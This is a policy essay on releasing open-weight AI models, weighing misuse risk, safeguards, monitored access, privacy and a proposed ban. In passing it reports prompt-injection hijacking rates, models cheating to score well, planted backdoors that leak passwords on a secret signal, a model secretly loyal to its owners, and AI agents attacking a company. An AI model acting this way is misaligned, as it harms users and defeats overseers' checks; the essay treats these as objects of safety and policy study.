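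Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones. The leading closed companies also don't always release their best models. The private-benchmark figure, however, may be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, and a host's technical mistakes can make a model look worse than it is.

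AISI's 70 short tasks ranged from exercises for people with little security training to ones for experts with more than ten years' experience. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on them as two closed models from February. The long attack that AISI describes in most detail has 32 steps, targets a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the long-attack results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and no defenders fight back on those networks.

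AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seemed to be closing. However, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February, and two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. AISI wouldn't predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The best of them gained full control of the target in about half of the cases, but Kimi K3 never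 did.

The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November 2026 that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could fall nine months behind. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and American companies have become better at stopping rivals from distilling their models. On one widely used index, the leading closed model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model scored 47.

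But open models can do better than closed ones on particular tasks. The same month, a security company found that two Chinese open models matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws planted in websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The company ran all seven inside its own attack software, so the results might differ with other tools. Overall, it seems reasonable to guess that open models lag closed ones by roughly half a year, though the gap varies widely between tasks.

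### What is the evidence of harm?

The most careful study by a developer is OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025. To find out how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if misused, OpenAI trained versions to be as capable as it could make them in biology and cyberattacks, then compared them with other models. The results were fairly reassuring. The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, they were at best slightly ahead of existing open-weight models and fell far short of human experts at correcting faulty laboratory procedures.

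OpenAI judged its own product against its own danger levels, and a good score on a test doesn't mean that someone could carry out an attack. The comparison is also out of date, which is a bigger problem. On Epoch's general index, gpt-oss scores about 141 and o3 about 147. Kimi K2.6, released less than nine months after gpt-oss, scores 151.6. The index doesn't measure skill in biology, but we can no longer assume that the best open models are weaker than o3.

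Later evidence on cyberattacks is more worrying. When browser makers fix a security flaw, they may publish the fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to Firefox to work out attacks on people who hadn't updated yet. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per release. This was a research demonstration, but many criminals could afford to do the same.

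Current open models also refuse very little. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and risky biology tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. AISI also found that the safeguards on recent open models hardly interfered with its work.

These comparisons measure both how careful the developers were and the effects of releasing weights. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published tests of how easily an attacker could hijack a model by hiding instructions in something it reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But on another test, which measured whether models cheat to get a good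 score, two of the worst results came from closed models, one of them also Google's. Nvidia could probably make its next open model much harder to hijack, but it couldn't stop users from removing those protections.

As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of known misuse is some evidence about the models available then, but much weaker evidence about models with new capabilities.

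### Can safeguards survive retraining?

Most safeguards teach a model to refuse to use knowledge it still has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring the knowledge by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data and training from scratch on the rest. The models still lacked this knowledge after more than ten times as much hostile retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

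The main weakness the researchers found was that the models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, with about 7 billion weights. Filtering the training data would be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because a model that knows nothing about software flaws can't help programmers fix them. It is also a better defence against a lone criminal than against a covert government project, because a government with its own biologists and plenty of chips could teach a model whatever the developer had left out.

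Other developers are making safeguards that sit outside the model. The French company Mistral has released a small model called Shieldstral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. This helps companies that want to run an open model responsibly, but criminals won't install it.

In 2026, AISI still thought no approach could guarantee the safety of an open-weight model, though it expected that combining several would meaningfully reduce the risk.

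### What are open weights good for?

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, including part of the work of an AISI team that studies the inside of models. Two studies that Help Net Security describes would also have been impossible through an ordinary hosted service. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a hidden fault in one of Alibaba's open models, which then leaked a project's passwords when it received a secret signal. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting fault in another model by changing a tiny part of its built-in memory. In both cases, outsiders discovered a danger by altering a model. The developer of a closed model could do the same experiments, but the public would learn only what the developer chose to report.

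Such faults are also a danger of open weights, because they were planted in the kind of file people download from strangers. But closed models could have hidden faults too, and their users are even less able to look for them.

Open weights also let scientists repeat experiments. If a scientist publishes a result about a hosted model and the company later retires it, nobody can check her work. With an open model, another scientist can run the same file ten years later, but usually can't repeat the training. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

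Releasing weights can also protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can use it on patients' records without sending them to anyone. A company that hosts models can promise not to store what customers send, but the hospital would have to trust the company to keep that promise.

Many users choose open models because they are cheap. On short cyber tasks that both models could solve reliably, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much larger for an older pair, with Claude Opus 4.5 at $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 28 cents. The bank Revolut reports that its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Attackers pay the lower prices too. One full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about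 $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro.

It isn't clear how much of the saving comes from openness. Hosts that sell the same open model have to compete on price, which surely helps, but V4-Pro may also be cheaper to run, which would be true even if DeepSeek had not released the weights. There is little evidence about the effect on the wider economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models specifically and had to rely on related research, such as an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national economies. Ordinary open-source software is a doubtful guide to the value of AI models, since it is usually free to run.

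Open weights also protect people from depending on a few companies or governments. The best example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Philip Rathle, an executive at the database company Neo4j, told a conference that Hugging Face used open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough. A company under attack can't wait for a model's host to decide whether its request to analyse malicious software is legitimate.

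Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks systems like the one that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, since a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, because a security company with expert staff could gain from the same release that exposed the hospital.

Governments fear that a foreign company or its government could cut off their access to AI models. Özcan and colleagues describe Mistral's open models as part of France's effort to gain more control over its AI. But a country that relies on open weights still depends on whoever makes the next model. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If Beijing told these companies to stop releasing weights,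 users would keep the models they had but gradually fall behind.

Hosted access might provide some of these benefits without a release. Privacy and independence would be the hardest to provide, since a user who needs a host can't have full privacy or full independence.

### How much does one more release add?

The total risk from Larch 2 is all the harm people could do with it. The added risk is only the harm they couldn't already do with public models. OpenAI studied both for gpt-oss. It compared the model with o3 to assess whether it was dangerous in itself, and with other open models to assess how much its release would change.

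Suppose criminals carry out 20 successful attacks a month using existing open models, and would carry out 50 with Larch 2. Releasing Larch 2 would then add 30 attacks a month. If another company will release an equally capable model six months later regardless, Larch 2's release adds 180 attacks in total, because the criminals would have had a similar model from then on.

This calculation may understate the benefit of the delay. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. If defenders used those six months to repair half of the flaws that Larch 2 could exploit, the later release would do less harm. But the delay achieves little if the defenders who most need the time don't have access to the closed models, or can't afford to repair the flaws they find.

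Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose 20 attacks a month are already possible, and five companies each release a model that makes another 30 possible. Each company can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, but together they have raised the number to 170. Each may also argue that a rival would soon have released something similar, and the rival may be making the same argument about them.

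This reasoning is sound for a single company that can't influence the others, but governments negotiating an agreement can decide about all five releases at once. They should compare 170 attacks with 20 if every company would comply, or with a number in between if companies in other countries would keep releasing weights. Whether that difference would justify a ban also depends on the ban's downsides and how well it would work.

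The added risk also depends on who uses the model. A criminal gang can't train its own, so the added risk is how much the new model improves on the best one the gang can already download. A covert project might have trained a better model than any open one, and then even a large improvement in open models would give it little. If it hasn't trained a good model yet, Larch 2 could save it years of work on data and experiments.

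The benefits of releasing Larch 2 should also be measured against what existing open models already provide. A hospital that wants to keep its records private can already download a capable model, so it would gain only the improvement Larch 2 offers over that model. The same is true of Revolut's savings and of most research on how to plant or find hidden faults. If Larch 2 were only slightly better than existing open models, releasing it would do little harm and little good. But researchers studying a dangerous ability that first appeared in Larch 2 would need Larch 2 itself.

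## What can monitored access replace, and whom does it watch?

A hospital could use Larch 2 without downloading it by sending questions to a copy on the company's computers. A scientist studying how the model works would need the company to let her do more than ask questions. How well monitored access can replace a download therefore depends on what the host allows. Monitored access also lets the host see what its users are doing.

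The idea goes back to *Structured Access* (2022), in which Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep their models and let people use them at arm's length. For this to work, the developer has to restrict how people use the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. No developer can do this perfectly, because a model's answers can help others train a similar model.

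### From asking questions to working inside the company

Anyone with an account can measure what Larch 2 can do and try to catch it misbehaving. One method is a honeypot, a staged situation in which the model could cheat, apparently without being caught. But testers who can only question the model will probably miss rare faults. If Larch 2 misbehaves in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

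If the host also lets the tester retrain a copy of the model, she can find out how easily retraining removes the safeguards, or whether the model has a hidden ability. She could also adapt the copy to a minority language. The host keeps the retrained copy, so it can test the copy before anyone uses it and reject training data that seems designed to remove the safeguards. But some researchers need to remove the safeguards to study them, and the host has to decide whether to believe each person who gives that reason.

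Other research requires seeing the numbers inside the model as it works. A researcher can train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in those numbers, to detect cheating even when the model's answer seems honest. If the host provides enough detail, she can also calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing.

A researcher supervised inside a secure site could use nearly everything the company's own staff use, but take home only her results. She could do almost all the research she could do with a downloaded model, and also study earlier versions of the model, as outsiders could on Plan A's research campuses.

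In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can't assess a model rigorously just by querying it, which was all that most recent audits had allowed. They wanted auditors to be able to examine the model's internals, retrain it, and see information about how the developer built it. They thought technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the risk of leaks low. A few auditors, such as the six METR employees at Anthropic, now have much of this access.

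Researchers disagree about which kind of access is most useful. Plan A's designers argue in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that, at least for now, training code and data are far easier to audit than weights, which they call "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". One commenter prefers access to the weights because researchers have more techniques for examining a finished model than for predicting its behaviour from its training. The same commenter points out that models still cheat even though companies presumably search their training data for chances to do so. Another commenter adds that the code and data may not reveal what a model has learned through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that developers increasingly use.

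One of the designers replied that he had the opposite intuition, but conceded that Plan A would hide most of the training data. The first commenter thinks nobody should be very confident either way. If weights matter more, publishing the research can't replace hands-on access, and the secure sites become more important than the public database.

Even at a secure site, the host can watch the research. Suppose the scientist suspects that Larch 2 is secretly loyal to its owners. The owners could work out what she suspects from her tests, then close her account or quietly give her a cleaner version of the model. If she had downloaded the weights, she could test the model in private. An agreement could reduce this problem by having a neutral body run the site and letting inspectors check which model had answered her.

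### Who may use the strongest models?

A host can also offer different models to different people. In September 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, customers may use the public model to find flaws in software but not to develop attacks that exploit them. This is a sensible line, since a programmer who wants to repair a flaw mostly needs to know where it is. Anthropic reports that its newest cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because they now allow customers to search for flaws. But an attacker could find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and then ask an open model to write the attack.

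Customers who want one of the restricted models have to ask the Anthropic staff who handle their account. That is easy for a large bank, but a volunteer who maintains free software used by thousands of companies may have no such contact, even though attackers would be very interested in flaws in that software.

Vetting also has to happen before an emergency. Advance approval would have helped Hugging Face in July, but nobody can list every organisation that will be attacked next year.

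Anthropic has developed a biology access programme for Mythos 5.1 with the US government. Governments have good reason to be involved in deciding who gets help with dangerous biology, but an international agreement would have to settle whether an American programme must admit qualified Chinese scientists. If it doesn't have to, monitored access could give those scientists less than open weights would have.

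### What does the host remember?

Some misuse becomes apparent only across several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another conversation about remote access or which security tools might detect an intruder. A security worker might ask either question, but seeing both could help the host recognize an attack.

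Making this connection requires a record of the first conversation. Hosts had promised many business customers zero data retention, meaning that the host keeps no record of their prompts or the model's answers. An automatic filter can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare the request with earlier ones.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a default rule to keep data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days on every platform that offered them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and customers could not opt out. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, customers could not use the models until they changed a setting to share data with the models' provider.

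Anthropic's August risk report called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It also acknowledged that customers would dislike the rule and that it could hurt Anthropic's business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it too.

OpenAI didn't follow. On 19 August it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which it describes in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026):

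1. The customer's prompts and the model's answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related conversations.
3. If they find any, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is, but its staff can't read the conversations.
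4. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the conversations with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It promised to keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and to give eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system is ready. Anthropic thus partly restored a privacy promise within three months of withdrawing it, and competition with OpenAI probably contributed.

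The new systems still keep records, but customers hold them. As The Stack points out, Anthropic's customers have to store data that the company's systems can monitor. If a hospital uses such a system, the host's employees can't browse its patients' records, but a court could still order the hospital to hand over its conversations with the model. The monitoring software also has to read the conversations to assess them. OpenAI's software reports only a category and a level of seriousness, but the company could change it to report more.

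Individuals get less protection than companies. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its consumer plans, free or paid, so a bank can get a stronger promise than someone who asks ChatGPT about a divorce. Even the bank can't rely on that promise indefinitely, because OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

### How much privacy would Plan A allow?

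Plan A sorts the uses of AI into three risk tiers and requires more monitoring for the more dangerous ones.

| Risk tier | Examples | Where the model runs | What the host keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | AI research | Research campus | Records in the campus's databases |
| High | Making robots or AI chips; research relevant to engineered pandemics | Inference data centre | Full records, which safety researchers can study |
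| Lower | Ordinary chatbots, medicine, law, architecture | Inference data centre | Nothing for some older models, and some records for others |

Users in the lower tier who get zero data retention would still face refusals and automatic misuse filters. Only models behind the frontier could run with full zero data retention, so a hospital would have to choose between the best model and the most private one.

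The tier depends on what the user is doing, which the host can find out only by examining the request. A program could examine requests without keeping a record, but it would sometimes be wrong. If a doctor asks how a dangerous virus spreads between patients, the program might treat the question as medicine or as pandemic research. If it treats the question as pandemic research, the host would keep the conversation.

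*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by a critic of the AI Futures Project, gives worldwide limits on the compute available at each level of privacy: up to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full zero data retention, up to 100 million with "probabilistic" zero data retention, and up to 100 billion with no promise of zero data retention. A Plan A co-author replied to the essay without disputing these figures.

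In a world of 8 billion people, 100,000 chips would be one for every 80,000 people, and 100 million would be one for every 80. Plan A's assumptions leave about 100 million chips for ordinary use at the start of 2029, all of which would fit within the limit for probabilistic privacy, so that limit might not matter at first. If the world's supply for ordinary use reached 100 billion chips, only about 0.1% of them could offer even partial privacy.

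Probabilistic privacy presumably means that the host keeps a random sample of conversations. Suppose it keeps 1%. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year should expect the host to keep about ten, without knowing which. Someone who plans an attack over 100 conversations has a 63% chance of leaving at least one record, but the recorded conversation might look innocent.

Privacy is probably limited because inspectors have to check what the chips were doing. Even a system that shows them only hashes, like the one in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, requires the data centre's owner to keep the original data for spot checks. If the owner could delete it, a company could claim that its chips had been answering private questions when they had been training a secret model. A limit of 100,000 chips would keep any such project fairly small.

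Storage that customers control might make the limits less necessary. The hospital could keep its own encrypted records for a few months and send one to the sealed facility only if the inspectors happened to pick it. The inspectors would learn whether the record matched its hash, and nothing about the patient. But if the hospital lost the record or refused to release it, the data centre might appear to have cheated.

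### Could a government watch a whole economy?

The critic worries most about what governments could do with the monitoring equipment. Plan A would concentrate AI use in data centres, where the critic argues that network taps would make it physically possible for governments to read almost everything. Businesses will use AI systems for advice, engineers for product design, and politicians for campaign planning, so a government that could read these conversations would know an enormous amount about everyone. The critic compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

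Governments could already tap telephones, but somebody had to listen to the calls. With AI systems doing that work, governments could search everyone's conversations for signs of tax evasion or dissent.

A promise not to keep the data would be easy to drop. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either government from abandoning the agreement, but the critic finds nothing comparable to make them honour zero data retention. Another commenter argues that for any plan to spread power, there is a similar plan that gives more power to the people carrying it out, and they have good reason to prefer it. China, for example, might ask why it should accept Plan A with zero data retention when it could have Plan A without it.

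The author who replied argued that other paths would be worse. If companies kept racing, he said, fewer of them, in fewer countries, would have the most advanced AI, and the public would know less about how they trained and governed it. He thinks only Plan S, the halt, could plausibly be less frightening. He also said Plan A would still work reasonably well with a much larger share of private use, or even without the ban on open weights.

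*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers a similar complaint from Krier, who works at an AI company, by arguing that the American government can already look inside data centres. The president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, or block its models with export controls. The response also argues that network taps spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what the American government can already see.

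*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that AI companies already monitor conversations. Months before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI banned the killer's ChatGPT account because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided not to. The essay also compares Plan A's chip rules to the American rules for drugs such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections.

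These replies show that people already have less privacy than they may think, and that Plan A could improve some things. But the drug comparison is about who owns the chips, while the critic is worried about the data that passes through them. The argument that taps spread power is strong for training code, which Plan A would publish anyway, but weak for a patient's conversation with a chatbot. The patient would hardly feel safer if a foreign government could read it as well.

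Having the equipment already in place also gives a government more than legal powers alone. As one commenter on the reply to Krier points out, a government trying to take over a company uses up a lot of political capital and may lose in court. A government that already has taps in every data centre could extend their use much more easily. The public might not notice, because Plan A's public records cover research campuses, and the conversations take place elsewhere.

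If a government broke its promise, users might be able to protect themselves by switching to a host in another country. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute, so people who distrust American hosts could look elsewhere. The essay on chip regulation casts doubt on this, since foreign companies generally comply when the United States orders them to block American users. Some users could get around the block with software that disguises their location, but most probably wouldn't.

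People could still run an existing open model on a computer at home. Plan A wouldn't involve searches for old models or require a licence for a laptop. Their conversations with the model would be private, but it would fall further behind newer models every year.

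## Can banning open weights be justified if algorithms leak anyway?

Under Plan A, anyone could read how the company trained Larch 2, but nobody could download its weights. Because the method would be public, the ban can seem to burden honest users without stopping dishonest ones. Its defenders reply that most people who might misuse Larch 2 could never train it themselves, however well they understood the method.

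### The argument in five premises

The full case for publishing research while banning open weights goes like this:

1. Weights give a capable model to people who don't have much compute.
2. Algorithms alone give those people much less.
3. Few rule-breakers can hide enough compute to make good use of the algorithms.
4. Monitored access keeps most of the benefits of open weights.
5. Public scrutiny of research is worth more than the help that published algorithms give to covert projects.

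The ban and the publication of research rest on different parts of this argument.

| Premise | Does the ban need it? | Does publication need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights help people with little compute | Yes | No |
| Algorithms alone help them much less | Yes | Yes |
| Few can hide enough compute | Yes | Yes |
| Monitored access keeps most benefits | Yes | No |
| Scrutiny is worth more than the leaks | No | Yes |

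If a gang could build Larch 2 from a description of the method, locking up the weights would be pointless and publishing the description would be reckless. But a government could accept the ban on open weights and reject publishing the research, if it thought the scrutiny from publishing wasn't worth the leaks. It could also publish the research and allow open weights, if it thought hosts would abuse their power over users.

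The premise that few people can hide enough compute seems right for training a model like Larch 2, but wrong for running one. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 3 million. A state might secretly gather several hundred thousand of those. Thousands of smaller groups could each hide 100, which seems enough to run the model though far too few to train it, and inspectors would probably never find them.

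The claim about public scrutiny is the hardest to test because nobody has measured how much publication improves regulation, but we can work out how much it would have to improve. In the earlier example where algorithms improved threefold a year, publishing the research instead of filtering it raised a covert project's chance of staying hidden long enough to succeed from 34% to 47%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a project exists and a 50% chance that its success would end in catastrophe. Publication then adds 0.2 × 0.13 × 0.5, or 1.3 percentage points, to the risk of catastrophe, and is worthwhile if better regulation reduces the risk by more than that.

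Rodriguez and Cox report that one of Plan A's designers puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%, which leaves plenty of risk for better regulation to remove. The METR researcher who writes for Planned Obsolescence says that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust AI systems with great power over them. Both are judgements, and someone who thought a covert project almost certain could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

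### A state, a gang and a laboratory

Suppose training Larch 2 takes 10²⁶ operations, about ten times as many as V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, but training runs don't reach a chip's on-paper speed. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could do about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, which works out at 1.3 × 10¹⁵ a second each. At a round 10¹⁵, the ban would affect three very different actors as follows:

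| | State with 500,000 hidden chips | Criminal group with 100 chips | University laboratory with 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to train Larch 2, given the full method and data | 2.3 days | 32 years | 32 years |
| Could it run downloaded weights? | Yes, in many copies | Yes | Yes |
| Main effect of the ban | Delays it | Stops it for some years | Burdens it |

A state could plausibly get hold of this many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Those smugglers only had to evade American export controls, and hiding chips from inspectors inside the country would presumably be harder. But it becomes easier for 500,000 chips to go missing as the total supply grows, and it is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom alone shipped chips equal to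 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, and that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months.

For such a state, 2.3 days of computing is negligible. The ban would still delay it, because it would have to replace whatever data Larch 2's company had kept private and get an unfamiliar recipe working. That might take months, though it is hard to say.

The delay could be much longer if training runs grow. Plan A assumes about 100 million chips for research at the start of 2029. If a tenth of them spent 100 days training one model, a covert project with 500,000 chips would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to repeat the run with the same methods. Downloading the weights would avoid this delay, which is one reason the *AI 2040 transparency plan* expects leaked weights to "greatly accelerate covert projects". The ban therefore matters more against a state under Plan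 A than it would today, provided the state can't steal the weights.

Banning open weights would, however, stop some poorer states from getting a leading model to retrain. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives the example of North Korea, which probably couldn't build such a model from scratch but might be able to retrain one on a large scale.

The criminal group can't train Larch 2, but it has enough chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3, for which Mozilla suggests at least 64 chips. The weights would let the group use Larch 2 without safeguards or monitoring. If they weren't released, the group would have only the published method, which would take 32 years to carry out on its chips. It could rent more chips, but under Plan A the large data centres that rent them out would also check what customers were running. The case for the ban is strongest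 for groups like this one, although the group could still use any open model released before the ban or try to trick a hosted model.

The laboratory has the same hardware as the gang, so a rule about chips can't distinguish between them, and a ban on downloads would apply to both. A host that vets its users can distinguish between them, so the argument depends heavily on the quality of monitored access. The laboratory would lose its private, permanent copy and would have to pay for time on somebody else's machines.

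People disagree about how much research would suffer. Another commenter on the same essay looked for safety research that used the full-size weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and found hardly any. Researchers mostly used models with 8 or 32 billion weights, which are cheaper to run. If that is typical, a ban on only the most capable models would leave most laboratories with the models they use. The essay's author replied that people do use models with 70 billion weights, that they will probably use larger ones in future, and that a model of that size can be close to the frontier.

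A ban on open weights would also burden some businesses. A critic of the AI Futures Project points out that open weights let a medium-sized company run a model on servers it physically controls, and let individuals buy access from small hosts that specialise in privacy. He compares this to strong encryption, which helps even people who never use it. If enough people use encryption, the government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to. Plan A's monitored access wouldn't replace these private options.

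### How long would the ban hold?

If algorithms keep improving, the gang won't have to wait 32 years. Suppose the computation needed to train a model as good as Larch 2 falls threefold each year. After five years it has fallen by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, from 10²⁶ operations to about 4 × 10²³. A hundred chips could do that in 48 days. If it instead falls sixfold each year, it reaches about 1.3 × 10²² operations after five years, which the same chips could do in a day and a half.

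We can also ask when the ban stops working. A group that is willing to train for 90 days on 100 chips can do about 7.8 × 10²³ operations. If a model costs C operations now and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, the number of years until the group can afford it is

log(C ÷ 7.8 × 10²³) ÷ log g.

| Yearly fall in training cost | Model that costs 10²⁶ now | Model that costs 10²⁸ now |
|---|---|---|
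| 1.5 times | 12 years | 23 years |
| 3 times | 4.4 years | 8.6 years |
| 6 times | 2.7 years | 5.3 years |

These delays apply to each new model. At present, anyone with enough chips can download a model about half a year behind the best closed ones. With a ban, and with algorithms improving threefold a year, a group with 100 chips would be about four years behind, and further behind if companies kept spending more on each model. The table also shows that if Plan A held algorithmic improvement to 1.5 times a year instead of 3, the delays would be nearly three times as long.

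The group in this calculation receives every improvement, including better data. The AI Futures Project guesses that 67% of the doublings would leak under total transparency, which would turn the 4.4 years into 6.6. Its guess for filtered transparency is 47%, which would make it 9.4 years. On these figures, publication would shorten the ban by almost three years. The true difference could be larger, because the 47% is a guess about covert projects, which can recruit spies and former employees more easily than most gangs can.

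Cheaper chips, by contrast, would shorten the time. If the group could afford twice as many every two years, the original 4.4 years would shrink to 3.4.

The value of a ban that lasts a few years depends on what people do in those years. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, guesses that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Nearly all of this comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by its count killed around 30 million people. It puts the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An extra 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance nearer 0.3%, or pandemics worse than COVID.

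Taking the guess at face value, a ban that kept such a model from amateurs for 4.4 years would save about 440,000 lives in expectation. After that, people would be exposed to the same risk unless other safeguards were in place. The essay's main suggestion is much better screening by companies that make DNA to order, including serious checks on their customers. According to the essay, this could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but not the risk from models that help with advanced weapons research. If governments set up the screening during the 4.4 years, the ban would have served most of its purpose by the time it stopped working, but if they did nothing else, it would only have postponed the problem.

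### Could new methods upgrade old models?

Anyone who has already downloaded Kimi K3 could try Larch 2's published training method on it. This is probably the best objection to banning open weights while publishing training methods, because publication would weaken the ban.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, takes the opposite view. According to the essay, some people opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could be "their own frontier lab". The essay says that people who have open weights today can use a model "but not improve upon it".

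That is too strong, because retraining a model usually takes far less computation than the original training. With 100 chips, retraining V4-Pro would take 116 days if it used a tenth of the original computation, and 12 days if it used a hundredth. The state with 500,000 chips would need about half an hour even if retraining used a tenth.

New methods can also improve old models. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported two attempts to teach reasoning to an open model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba had already released. Applying DeepSeek's new training method directly got the model to solve 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. Training it on answers written by R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, got it to 73%. The method was useful by itself, but a stronger model's answers were more useful. A gang that wanted to repeat the better result with Larch 2 would have to extract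 many answers from its host, which could try to stop the gang.

OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss is more reassuring, since even the versions that OpenAI retrained to be dangerous did worse than o3. But the experiment couldn't test methods that nobody had invented yet. Some of those methods won't improve old models, because a new architecture generally requires training from scratch. Methods applied after pre-training are more worrying, since people can use them on any model whose weights they already have.

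One harsh critic of Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, wants criminal penalties for publishing AI research but is willing to leave models already in wide use available. He thinks these models probably won't contribute to a loss of human control, however people combine or configure them. This is only his opinion, and it doesn't address hacking or biological weapons.

The upgrade objection weakens the case for publication more than the case for the ban. If future methods will make open models more dangerous, each new release provides a better model to upgrade, which is a reason to start the ban early. The same risk is a reason to publish methods more selectively. Auditors could test each new method on the best open models before it left the research campus, and withhold it if the result was alarming. Plan A already allows a small amount of sensitive information to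 stay secret, and methods that cheaply upgrade old models seem at least as sensitive as most training data.

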